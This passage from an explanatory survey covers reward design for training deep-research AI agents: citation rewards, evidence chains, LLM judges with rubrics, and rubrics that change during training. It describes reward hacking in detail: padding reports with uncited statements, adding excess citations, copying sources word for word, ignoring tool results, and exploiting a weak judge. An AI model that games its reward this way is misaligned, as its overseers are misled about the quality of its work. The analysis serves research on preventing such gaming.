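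For difficult questions with widely varying search lengths, Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that designers should stop long attempts from dominating the update before adding a reward or penalty for searching. Length penalties didn't prevent repeated calls while long attempts still dominated.

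## How is citing sources rewarded, and how is that reward gamed?

Some recipes also reward the agent for citing its sources, because a correctness reward gives a correct guess the same score as a researched answer, and reports have no answer key. A full citation check would have to establish that the source exists, that it supports the sentence it is attached to, and that the agent relied on it.

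### DR Tulu's citation reward

DR Tulu's search tools give every retrieved passage an ID, and the agent wraps each claim in a tag that lists the IDs of its sources. Shao and colleagues score a finished report as follows:

1. The software extracts the report's claims and the IDs attached to each.
2. For a claim with citations, an LLM judge rates the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). It also rates the cited text as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). If a claim cites several passages, the judge reads them together.
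3. A claim without citations gets 1 for relevance. It gets 1 for support if the judge decides that it needs no citation, and 0 if it does need one.
4. The software combines the two ratings into an F1 score for each claim, with support as recall and relevance as precision, and averages the scores.

The last part of the reward checks for invented sources:

- citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that exist

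The share is 0 if the report cites nothing. The table scores a short report on J. D. Salinger with four claims.

| Claim | Citations | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Catcher in the Rye* came out in 1951. | Two passages that give the date | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salinger moved to Cornish, New Hampshire, in 1953. | One passage that mentions the move but not the year | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
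| A local builder designed his house. | One invented ID | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A house can tell us something about its owner. | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.67. Three of the four cited IDs exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70.

The relevance rating rarely changes the score, because a passage that supports a claim must also be relevant to it, and a claim without support scores 0 whether or not the passage is relevant. In practice, a fully supported claim scores 1 and a partially supported claim scores 0.67 rather than 0.5.

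### Weaknesses in the formula

The weaknesses below are inferences from the formula. Shao and colleagues don't discuss them or report that DR Tulu exploited them.

Claims that need no citation score 1, so an agent can add them to dilute the effect of unsupported claims on the score. Suppose a report makes ten claims that need sources, six fully supported and four unsupported, and every cited ID exists. The table shows the effect of adding statements of common knowledge.

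| Added statements | Average F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The four unsupported claims are still there, but they count for less. A report containing only common knowledge and no citations earns 0.6, and adding one real, relevant citation raises this to 1. The rubric judge should give such a report a low score for content, but padding could still raise the overall reward if it leaves the rubric score unchanged.

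The formula also doesn't penalize excess citations. The judge reads all the passages for a claim together, so one good passage can make up for several useless ones. Extra citations can even make an invented source count for less. If one of four IDs is invented, 75% of them exist, but adding 16 real IDs raises that share to 95%.

An agent might also raise its score by repeating itself, since each rewording of a well-supported fact can count as another claim. Shao and colleagues publish a DR Tulu report on a CACNA1A gene mutation. The report cites one source five times, each time largely to support the point that the related disorders are inherited dominantly. It leaves much of its interpretation outside the citation tags, then adds a short cited statement of a more basic fact. One example can't show that the reward caused this pattern, but the reward formula would do little to discourage it.

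### Copying the source

Shao and colleagues describe one exploit, copying retrieved text word for word. A copied sentence is always fully supported by its source, while a sentence that combines two sources or draws a conclusion from them might get only partial credit.

Suppose the judge finds full support for 70% of the agent's own sentences, partial support for 20% and none for 10%. Their average F1 is 0.83, so the citation reward is 0.90 if the cited IDs are real. If every sentence is instead copied from the source it cites, the reward rises to 1. The copied sentences don't have to help answer the question, because the judge checks relevance only between the source and the claim.

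DR Tulu discourages copying separately from the citation reward. During training, a language model can add negative rubrics that deduct points for copying. DR Tulu gives no figures for how often the agent copied before or after such a deduction.

### Turning the reward off and on again

The citation reward needs many calls to the judge, which greatly slowed training. Shao and colleagues turned it off after step 650 because it had stopped rising and no longer seemed to improve performance. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped, and kept it on until training ended at step 4,000. The reward was off for about two thirds of the run.

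They also tested the effect of turning it off. Starting from the same model at step 650, they trained one version with the citation reward and one without it until step 1,300:

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The DR Tulu paper uses this test as evidence that the rubric reward drives the agent's gains. The test supports that view for overall report quality, but it is weaker evidence about citations. Both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test shows only that the agent could do without it for another 650. The main run went without it for four times as long.

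The four-benchmark average is also insensitive to citation quality. Citation precision and recall make up half the score on SQAv2, a benchmark of scientific literature reports, and the other three benchmarks don't measure them separately. If both fell by 10 points, the SQAv2 score would fall by 5 and the average by 1.25.

The test and the later drop are compatible, because the agent may keep its citation behavior for several hundred steps without a reward and then gradually lose it. Shao and colleagues don't say how large the drop was or whether the last 650 steps fully reversed it.

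The finished agent scored 90.5 for citation precision and 71.6 for recall on SQAv2, up from 65.3 and 51.6 after the cold start. A Gemini model judged these scores, while GPT-4.1-mini supplied the training reward, so the gain isn't just from learning to please one judge. But without a run that omitted the citation reward, we can't tell how much of the gain came from that reward.

### Checking a chain of evidence

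Citations can also help distinguish research from guessing on short-answer questions. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, proposes Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) for this purpose.

Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop facts, each of which states one link in the chain. Placeholders stand for the hidden entities that the agent has to find. The question about the architect of Salinger's house might become:

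1. E2 wrote *The Catcher in the Rye*.
2. E2 lived in E1 for decades.
3. E0 designed E1.

E0 is the final answer. These facts serve as the rubric, and they stay fixed throughout training. To score an attempt, CaRR checks three things:

- **Entities:** A judge reads the final response and looks for an explicit name for each placeholder. A fact counts only if the response names every entity in it.
- **Support:** The software collects what the agent saw of the pages it cites, up to a maximum of 20 pages. The judge then decides whether this text fully supports each fact. The limit prevents the agent from raising its score by citing a huge number of pages.
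- **Connection:** Starting from the final answer, the software moves from one supported fact to the next if they share an entity. Facts that it can't reach don't count.

The evidence score is the number of connected facts divided by the total. Suppose an agent names the right architect but the wrong house, picking another one by the same architect. Facts 1 and 3 have support, but fact 2 does not. Fact 3 mentions the architect, so it counts. Fact 1 is connected to the architect only through fact 2, so it doesn't count. The score is 1/3, but it would be 2/3 without the connection check.

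The names don't have to match the ones used to build the question. So unlike Zhao and colleagues' partial credit, CaRR doesn't need a list of the correct entities.

### Combining evidence with correctness

Zhang and colleagues use the evidence score in a version of GRPO called C-GRPO. If V is an attempt's evidence score and M is the highest score in its group, the reward is:

- correct answer: 0.7 + 0.3 × V / M
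- wrong answer, format error or attempt over the limits: 0

An agent gets no reward for good citations when its answer is wrong, so if every attempt fails, dividing by the standard deviation can't magnify a small citation bonus.

The effect on shortcuts depends on how hard the question is. The table compares correct attempts with full evidence to those with only a fifth of it, which earn 0.76.

| Group of eight attempts | Advantage with full evidence | Advantage of a shortcut | Advantage of a wrong answer |
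|---|---|---|---|
| One with full evidence, one shortcut, six wrong | +2.02 | +1.40 | −0.57 |
| Four with full evidence, four shortcuts | +1 | −1 | No wrong answers |

Training still reinforces the shortcut on the hard question, though less than the full solution, and strongly discourages it on the easy one. A reward based only on correctness would give all eight attempts at the easy question an advantage of zero, whereas C-GRPO can keep training the agent to gather evidence after it has learned to answer a question correctly every time.

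### Results against a correctness reward

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 synthetic questions, using the same cold start for each reward. They limited the context to 64,000 tokens during training and tested with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. The table shows accuracy averaged over BrowseComp, its Chinese version, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA.

| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
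|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
| Correctness reward (GRPO) | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Partial credit for wrong answers (E-GRPO) | 28.5% | 30.5% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| Correctness and evidence (C-GRPO) | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

The correctness reward clearly improved both models with the shorter context, but with the longer one it left them slightly worse than they were after the cold start. C-GRPO improved them with both, which suggests that they learned a way of searching that benefits from a longer context.

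E-GRPO did worse than the plain correctness reward for the larger model at 64,000 tokens, although Zhao and colleagues had reported gains at both of the sizes they tested. Zhang and colleagues proposed a competing method, so their version of E-GRPO may not be the best one. But they also found that their own evidence score did harm when they gave it to wrong answers:

| Version of the reward | Average accuracy, 4B, 128,000 tokens |
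|---|---|
| Full C-GRPO | 36.6% |
| Without identifying entities | 34.3% |
| Without the connection check | 31.9% |
| Correctness only | 28.7% |
| Evidence score for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

The last version did worse than having no evidence reward. When a group has few correct attempts or many that run over the limits, some wrong answers get positive advantages, which Zhang and colleagues say happens often early in training.

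Without the connection check, the agent learned to hack the reward by finding entities that satisfied individual facts but had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy also varied with the weight given to the evidence score, averaging 30.8% at a weight of 0.1, 36.6% at 0.3 and 32.4% at 0.5.

The benefit carried over to reports, even though the model had trained only on short-answer questions. On DeepResearch Bench, the larger model scored 39.3 after training with the correctness reward and 42.0 after training with C-GRPO.

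### What the shortcuts looked like

One training question asked who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. It described the road through a chain of clues that ran from a fundraising body to a hospital, a city, the city's bus station and a highway. The agent trained with the correctness reward found the road and the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but never identified the city. It briefly considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then stopped because it judged the source for the transfer to be enough. The C-GRPO agent searched for about twice as many rounds and established that the city was Kingston, Ontario.

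The same habit produced a wrong answer on a BrowseComp question about the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel. After 37 rounds, the agent trained on correctness guessed David Ignatius and cited a real page showing that he is American, but nothing connected him to the spy. The C-GRPO agent identified the spy and correctly answered that the journalist was Australian.

Even this successful answer cites a source that doesn't fully match the question. In the question, the spy's husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but in the source, an old acquaintance recognized him. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning and cited the source anyway.

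Zhang and colleagues also measured evidence on a set of BrowseComp questions, using the larger model. Each question had 10.1 facts on average:

| Average per question | Cold start | Correctness reward | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts supported | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Facts connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Training on correctness alone reduced the amount of evidence, as one would expect if this training encouraged shortcuts. C-GRPO increased the amount, but the agent still connected only about half the facts. C-GRPO also trains on a reward close to this measure, so the accuracy gains are more convincing than the increase in evidence.

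The judge seems fairly reliable. In a manual check of 10 attempts, it correctly judged 97.7% of entities and 95.1% of supported facts. But the attempts came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the agent learned to exploit the judge's mistakes during training.

### Tool-call hacking

An agent can search, cite real pages and answer correctly without using what it found. *Proof-of-Use*, from Renmin University of China and the electronics company OPPO, defines tool-call hacking as earning a high reward for format and correctness with reasoning that doesn't depend on what the tools return.

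The paper's three measures include the entropy of the agent's tool use and the share of calls that go to each tool. Entropy is 0 if the agent always uses the same tool and 1 if it uses all tools equally. For DeepResearcher, entropy fell during training. A version retrained with more tools made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the page reader.

Neither measure proves tool-call hacking, since an agent might prefer web search because it works best. The third test, which is more direct, replaces the text of a search result with the single word "content". In the published example, DeepResearcher reasons as if it had found the information, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use recognizes that the result is useless and tries another tool. *Proof-of-Use* describes this contrast as consistent but doesn't report how often each agent failed the test.

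### Rewarding the use of evidence

Proof-of-Use requires the agent to start each reasoning step after a tool call by stating whether the result was helpful and, if so, which passages it used. The reward then has three parts:

- **Citation:** A step earns +1 if its verdict has valid syntax, cites existing passages when it is "yes" and cites none when it is "no". Otherwise it earns −1. The software averages these scores.
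- **Sensitivity:** The software changes the evidence at one randomly chosen step and measures how the probability of a "yes" verdict changes. If the agent had said yes, the software replaces the cited text with unrelated text, and the agent earns more the further the probability falls. If it had said no, the software inserts a plausible passage written by a language model, and the agent earns more the further the probability rises.
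- **Answer:** Early in training, this part mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent gets more questions right, the weight shifts to correctness.

The final reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. The sensitivity part is 0.7 if corrupting the evidence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.2, but only 0.05 if the probability falls to 0.85.

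The citation part gives full marks to an agent that declares every result unhelpful. The sensitivity part fixes this, but it tests only whether the agent correctly judges if a passage is on topic. The agent could still ignore the passage in its reasoning. Training on the inserted passages may also teach the agent to accept false information, because the passages don't have to be true and the agent earns more reward for accepting them.

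Correctness also counts for at most a third of the reward. Suppose one attempt gives a correct answer but largely ignores its evidence, scoring 0.05 for sensitivity and 0.3 for support. Another gives a wrong answer that follows from its evidence, scoring 0.7 for sensitivity and 1 for support. Both have perfect citation scores. The table shows their rewards as the weight of support within the answer part decreases.

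| Weight of support | Correct, weak use of evidence | Wrong, strong use of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Early in training, the wrong answer can therefore earn more. This is the opposite of C-GRPO, which gives wrong answers nothing.

### Results of Proof-of-Use

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a cold start on trajectories from GPT-5. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the LLM-judged scores average as follows:

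| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Proof-of-Use, cold start only | 41.9 |
| DeepResearcher, more tools | 60.2 |
| DeepResearcher | 61.8 |
| Proof-of-Use | 67.4 |

Proof-of-Use led on all seven benchmarks by this measure, but other agents beat it on three by F1. DeepResearcher did slightly worse on average when given more tools, which fits the paper's argument that an agent doesn't learn to choose between sources from a reward for format and correctness.

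The agents also answered biomedical questions while they had access to an extra tool that was useless for the task. On the BioASQ benchmark, adding the tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 and Proof-of-Use's score only from 45.6 to 43.9.

These comparisons don't isolate the reward, because the Proof-of-Use agent also had a different cold start and reasoning format. The tests of individual parts are more informative. Without the term that checks whether evidence supports the answer, training became unstable and often collapsed. Checking two steps for sensitivity instead of one made training more stable and improved the final result.

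### What each method leaves unchecked

| | DR Tulu | CaRR with C-GRPO | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | All claims in a report | Facts stated in the question | The final answer |
| Evidence used for the check | Passages cited for that claim | All cited pages together | Passages cited during the search |
| Correctness | Left to the rubric reward | Required for any reward | Part of the reward, with growing weight |
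| Dependence on evidence | Not tested | Not tested | Tested through the verdict at one step |
| Main remaining gap | Padding and copying | Citations attached to the wrong sentence | Reasoning that ignores a passage judged helpful |

DR Tulu's reward checks each claim against its own citations, while CaRR checks each fact against everything the agent cited. Under CaRR, a response can therefore attach sources to the wrong sentences and still get the full score, which makes it harder for readers to verify a particular sentence.

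CaRR also depends on questions that state their conditions explicitly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not transfer directly to training on open-ended questions, where some requirements are unstated. DR Tulu's reward doesn't have this limitation, but it can't detect important omissions in a well-cited report.

None of the three rewards checks whether the source is reliable. If a web page contains a false statement, an agent that repeats it with a citation gets full credit for support. CaRR offers some protection because the final answer must match the answer key. However, a false page can still support the other facts in the chain. For a report, only the rubric could catch the error.

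## How can a judge with a rubric score a whole report?

Citation rewards can't detect what a report leaves out, so designers also have an LLM judge score its content against a rubric.

### The rubric score

Shao and colleagues use the following score for DR Tulu, where w is the weight of a criterion and J is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.

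- rubric score = (sum of w × J over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a report loses points for meeting it. The table shows scores for an imaginary overview of treatments for a rare disease.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the standard first treatment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compares the side effects of the main drugs | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
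| Explains how strong the trial evidence is | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends a drug that regulators have withdrawn | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The last column adds up to 2 and the positive weights add up to 6, so the score is 0.33. If the report had not recommended the withdrawn drug, the score would be 0.67. An empty report gets 0, and a report that only recommends the withdrawn drug gets −0.33.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, 2026) instead gives credit for avoiding a fault and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The example then scores (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 8 = 0.50, and an empty report scores 0.25. For any one question, each score is a linear function of the other, so both give the same advantages if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The choice matters only if a recipe skips that division or adds other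 terms to the reward.

### SFR-DeepResearch's scores and ranks

DR Tulu's rubrics change as the agent learns, but in most recipes a model writes the rubric once, before training. For SFR-DeepResearch, Nguyen and colleagues had a language model write the instructions and rubrics for a set of open-ended questions. During training, a judge scores each report separately on criteria such as factuality, compliance with the instructions, writing and citations, and also ranks the valid reports in each group. The reward is a weighted sum of the separate scores and a score for the rank.

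Nguyen and colleagues don't give the weights or explain how a rank becomes a score. They also tested their agents only on short-answer benchmarks, so their results don't show whether this reward improves reports.

### Step-DeepResearch's strict mapping

The Chinese company StepFun describes a 32-billion-parameter report writer in its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). To create each example, a strong language model first writes a hidden summary of a task and a rubric for it. The model labels each criterion as an explicit requirement, an implicit one or a fault to avoid. It then writes the user's question from the rubric and labels the criteria again. If the two sets of labels differ, the software discards the example. A separate judge checks that the summary, rubric and question fit together.

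Checking dozens of criteria with a large model would have been too slow and expensive during training. StepFun therefore trained a smaller judge on a strong model's scores and explanations. This judge chooses between three verdicts, which the software converts to 1 or 0:

| Verdict | Positive criterion | Negative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0 | 1 |
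| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |

A 1 on a negative criterion subtracts points from the report's score, so a partial verdict always counts against the report. In the example above, the incomplete comparison of side effects would earn no points, and the score would fall from 0.33 to 0.17 with DR Tulu's denominator.

StepFun first scored each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0, as DR Tulu does. It dropped this scale because strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about which criteria were partially satisfied. That disagreement could make the reward unstable.

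The mapping removes only some of this noise. On a positive criterion, confusing "partially" with "not" no longer changes the score, but confusing "fully" with "partially" now changes it by 1 instead of 0.5. If judges confuse each pair equally often, the average error stays the same. A clearer benefit is that the agent can't collect points by touching on every topic superficially. But it also earns nothing extra when it goes from ignoring a topic to covering half of it, which could slow early learning.

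StepFun trains with PPO instead of GRPO, and the judge gives one reward at the end of the attempt.

### DeepRubric's evidence trees

*DEEPRUBRIC* argues that a question alone rarely reveals what a good report should contain. Its developers therefore collect the evidence first:

1. They pick a topic from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia or from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits the topic into narrower questions, and the software retrieves documents for each one. This repeats until the tree is up to three levels deep, with about 39 end points on average.
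3. The model selects about five end points, merges them into one research question and writes criteria from their evidence.
4. GPT-5.1 checks the result, then keeps, revises or drops it.

This process produced 9,064 questions with an average of seven criteria each. About 58% of the criteria are factual and come with supporting passages, which the judge also receives. The rest concern reasoning, such as whether the report makes a useful comparison. GPT-5.1 revised 91.5% of the original examples, most often because the question and rubric didn't match.

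The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the software divides by 4 and takes the weighted average. This rubric score makes up half the total reward:

- reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

A report that fails every criterion can therefore still earn up to 0.5. The other terms closely follow DR Tulu's, except that the search term reaches its maximum at six tool calls instead of three queries.

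### What the 13-fold saving compares

*DEEPRUBRIC* reports that its agent matches DR Tulu's average score on three report benchmarks with about one-thirteenth of the GPU hours for reinforcement learning. The comparison uses an earlier DR Tulu run, not the final one. Both agents started from Qwen3-8B but differed in many other ways.

| | *DEEPRUBRIC* | DR Tulu, earlier run | DR Tulu, final |
|---|---|---|---|
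| GPU hours | 750 (A100) | 9,700 (H100) | 27,000 (H100) |
| Updates | 140 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| Search during training | Local corpora | Live web | Live web |
| Cold-start examples | 200 | About 16,000 | About 16,000 |
| Average after cold start | 60.8 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Final average | 68.3 | 68.2 | 69.8 |

The final DR Tulu scores 1.5 points higher than DeepRubric's agent, but its training took 36 times as many GPU hours. Most of that extra training raised the score very little, so how much compute DeepRubric saves depends heavily on which DR Tulu checkpoint it is compared with.

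Local search probably explains part of the saving, since DR Tulu often had to wait for live search services. The difference in chips reduces the saving, because an H100 does more computation per hour than an A100.

DeepRubric's agent also needed far fewer attempts than DR Tulu's, though its paper gives conflicting figures. The listed batch size implies about 9,000 attempts, while the statement that training covered all 8,886 questions about once implies about 71,000. DR Tulu's earlier run made about 486,000 if it used the same batch size as the final run. Even at the higher figure, DeepRubric's agent made about a seventh as many attempts, and each took about half as much GPU time.

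The rubrics seem to account for part of the result. Under the same recipe, 75 updates with the tree's rubrics gave an average of 67.1, compared with 63.3 to 64.8 for rubrics that a model wrote from the finished question. However, the tree's rubrics reached only 65.6 without GPT-5.1's revisions. The experiment also doesn't show how much longer the other versions would have needed to catch up, so it doesn't establish that better rubrics alone produced a 13-fold saving.

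DeepRubric's agent gained little from training beyond 190 updates. By update 285, its score on the scientific literature benchmark SQAv2 had fallen from 86.3 to 84.6, while its score on DeepResearch Bench had risen only from 43.1 to 43.8. Its developers think the agent had learned most of what it could from the fixed corpora. They also report that later answers contained more claims, some without adequate support.

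### What the rubric's author could not know

A rubric can reward only what its author knew to ask for.

| Recipe | Author of the rubric | Information available | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, initial rubrics | GPT-4.1 | Web results for the original question | Facts that this search misses |
| SFR-DeepResearch | Unnamed model | Not specified | Recent or specialist facts, if it couldn't search |
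| Step-DeepResearch | Unnamed strong model | A few examples and templates | Facts missing from its own training |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | DeepSeek-V3.2, with revisions by GPT-5.1 | Passages from two stored collections | General news after 2018, law, clinical practice |

For about 4,000 of DR Tulu's 9,000 training questions, Shao and colleagues used rubrics from an existing dataset and skipped the initial search.

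StepFun's checks can show that a rubric fits its question, but they don't test whether the rubric's factual requirements are true. DeepRubric's criteria are better supported, but the support can be out of date. An agent may lose points for correctly recalling a development from 2020 that contradicts the 2018 encyclopedia.

A fixed rubric is also written before the agent's later training reports exist. Its writer can list the facts that should appear but has to guess which faults the agent will develop. DeepRubric leaves little room for such guesses, because its final check treats criteria with negative weights as a problem unless they are clearly justified.

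### Fooling the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on fixed rubrics for a long time. The model answered medical and science questions without search tools, in at most 2,000 tokens, so the results apply only indirectly to deep-research agents.

They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. GPT-4o-mini judged one version, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger but more expensive model, judged the other. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's had to come from the judges.

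Every 25 training steps, the three panel members reviewed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied. The table shows the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

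With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score leveled off. The model's score on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The 14B and 32B models learned to exploit the weak judge at a similar rate, so a more capable agent doesn't solve the problem.

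The evidence against the strong judge is less clear. On separate answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15–28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes this less likely. Each setting also had only one training run.

The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size:

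- **Partly met (36%):** The criterion asked for several things and the answer had only some of them.
- **Never stated (35%):** The judge inferred a claim or explanation that the answer didn't contain.
- **Too loosely matched (29%):** The answer discussed the right topic or a related idea, but didn't make the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges had to choose yes or no, and were told to choose yes only if the answer met every part of a criterion. StepFun's strict mapping therefore wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, because a judge can still call a partial answer complete. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements, as DeepRubric's instructions specify, should help more with the first group.

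### Satisfying the rubric with a worse answer

The second problem remains even if the judge applies the rubric correctly. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

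| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove that the rubric's balance caused the decline.

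The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because the panel had instructions to penalize padding and pay special attention to false claims. A user who wants a long report might mind the extra length less. But the loss of factual correctness would matter at any length, and a rubric that mainly lists facts to include can't catch a false statement about something else.

Another result suggests that much of the training taught the model which content earns points. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the medical rubric and 0.25 when it didn't, so the model could already write most of the required content. Training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38 without the rubric in the prompt. Research agents may differ, because they often have to find facts that the model can't supply without searching.

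### Which remedies helped?

A stronger judge helped most, reducing the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric. Some decline remained because a judge can't enforce a requirement that isn't in the rubric.

Stopping earlier also helped a little. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose the stopping point without an expensive panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much lower a probability the model assigns to those answers when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric, and they propose ending training when it stops shrinking.

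In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training reward didn't show when the panel score had peaked. Using the gap to choose a checkpoint helped only slightly. On medical questions, the last checkpoint scored at most 1.81% below the best panel score, compared with at most 0.13% for the checkpoint chosen by the gap. Early stopping limits exploitation of the judge, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

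Mahmoud and colleagues did not test three more direct remedies: changing the weights, adding negative criteria and updating the rubric during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, while *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step so that the model doesn't keep optimizing the same list. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge known biases so they can see when a model starts exploiting them and test remedies under controlled conditions.

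### Scores or ranks?

Another option is to ask the judge which of several reports is best. *ArenaRL* (2026) argues for comparing pairs of attempts on open-ended tasks instead of giving each attempt a separate score. *ArenaFlow* (2026) takes the same approach, to avoid a situation in which scores can no longer separate better attempts from worse ones. It runs a knockout tournament within each group of N attempts and turns the final ranks into rewards, with rank 0 for the winner:

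- reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

The winner always gets 1 and the last-placed report always gets 0, however good or bad the group is. The next table shows the advantage of the best report in three groups of four. The last column assumes that the tournament ranks the reports without ties.

| Rubric scores in the group | Score minus the mean | Score, also divided by the standard deviation | Rank, divided by the standard deviation |
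|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | +0.60 | +1.73 | +1.34 |
| 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.08 | +0.02 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | +1.34 |

When all the reports are poor, ranking reinforces the best of them as strongly as it would reinforce an excellent one. Dividing rubric scores by the standard deviation has nearly the same effect, as the second row shows. Only subtracting the mean, without dividing, makes a small update when the scores differ slightly.

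Reinforcing the best of a poor group can help, because an agent that starts out badly has to learn from slightly better attempts. It does harm when the judge's preference has little to do with quality. If four reports all miss the point and the judge prefers the longest, ranking teaches the agent to write longer reports. Rubric scores would at least produce no update if all four failed the same criteria.

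Ranking works better than rubric scoring when the rubric is too coarse to separate good reports. Four reports might meet every criterion and all score 1, even though one explains the evidence much better than the others. A judge that compares the reports directly can give that one a higher reward.

Nguyen and colleagues' combination of scores and ranks could in principle offer both benefits. But they also divide by the group's standard deviation, so when the separate scores are equal, the rank alone determines the update, however small its weight. One solution would be to rank only reports that reach a minimum rubric score, so that the agent gets no credit when an unacceptable report beats a worse one.

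## Do rubrics that change during training work better than fixed ones?

A fixed rubric can't penalize faults its author didn't foresee, and it can't distinguish between reports that all meet its criteria. DR Tulu's recipe therefore adds and removes criteria throughout training, a method called Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics. In the DR Tulu paper's own comparison, this raised benchmark averages by up to two points. With fixed rubrics, DeepRubric's agent did about as well as an earlier DR Tulu run, so the advantage of changing rubrics may depend on how good the fixed rubric is and how often the agent sees the same question.

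### How DR Tulu updates a rubric

Each training question has its own rubric, which changes as follows:

1. Before training, the software searches the web or a collection of papers for the original question. A language model writes criteria from the top ten results, and these initial criteria stay for the whole run.
2. Whenever the question comes up in training, the agent makes eight attempts at it.
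3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the eight attempts with their search results, and the existing criteria. It then proposes up to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are enough.
4. The judge scores every attempt on all the criteria, old and new, and the agent learns from the resulting rubric score.
5. For each criterion that isn't an initial one, the software computes the standard deviation of the eight verdicts. It discards criteria with a standard deviation of zero and keeps the five with the highest values for the next time the question comes up.

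New positive criteria reward strengths or relevant facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and new negative criteria penalize faults that several attempts share, such as copying text from sources. GPT-4.1 is prompted to write negative criteria only for clear mistakes, and not to write both a positive and a negative version of the same criterion.

The method works because GPT-4.1 has more information than the agent had in any single attempt. If one attempt in eight finds an important new trial, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion that rewards mentioning it, and training then favors attempts that find the trial.

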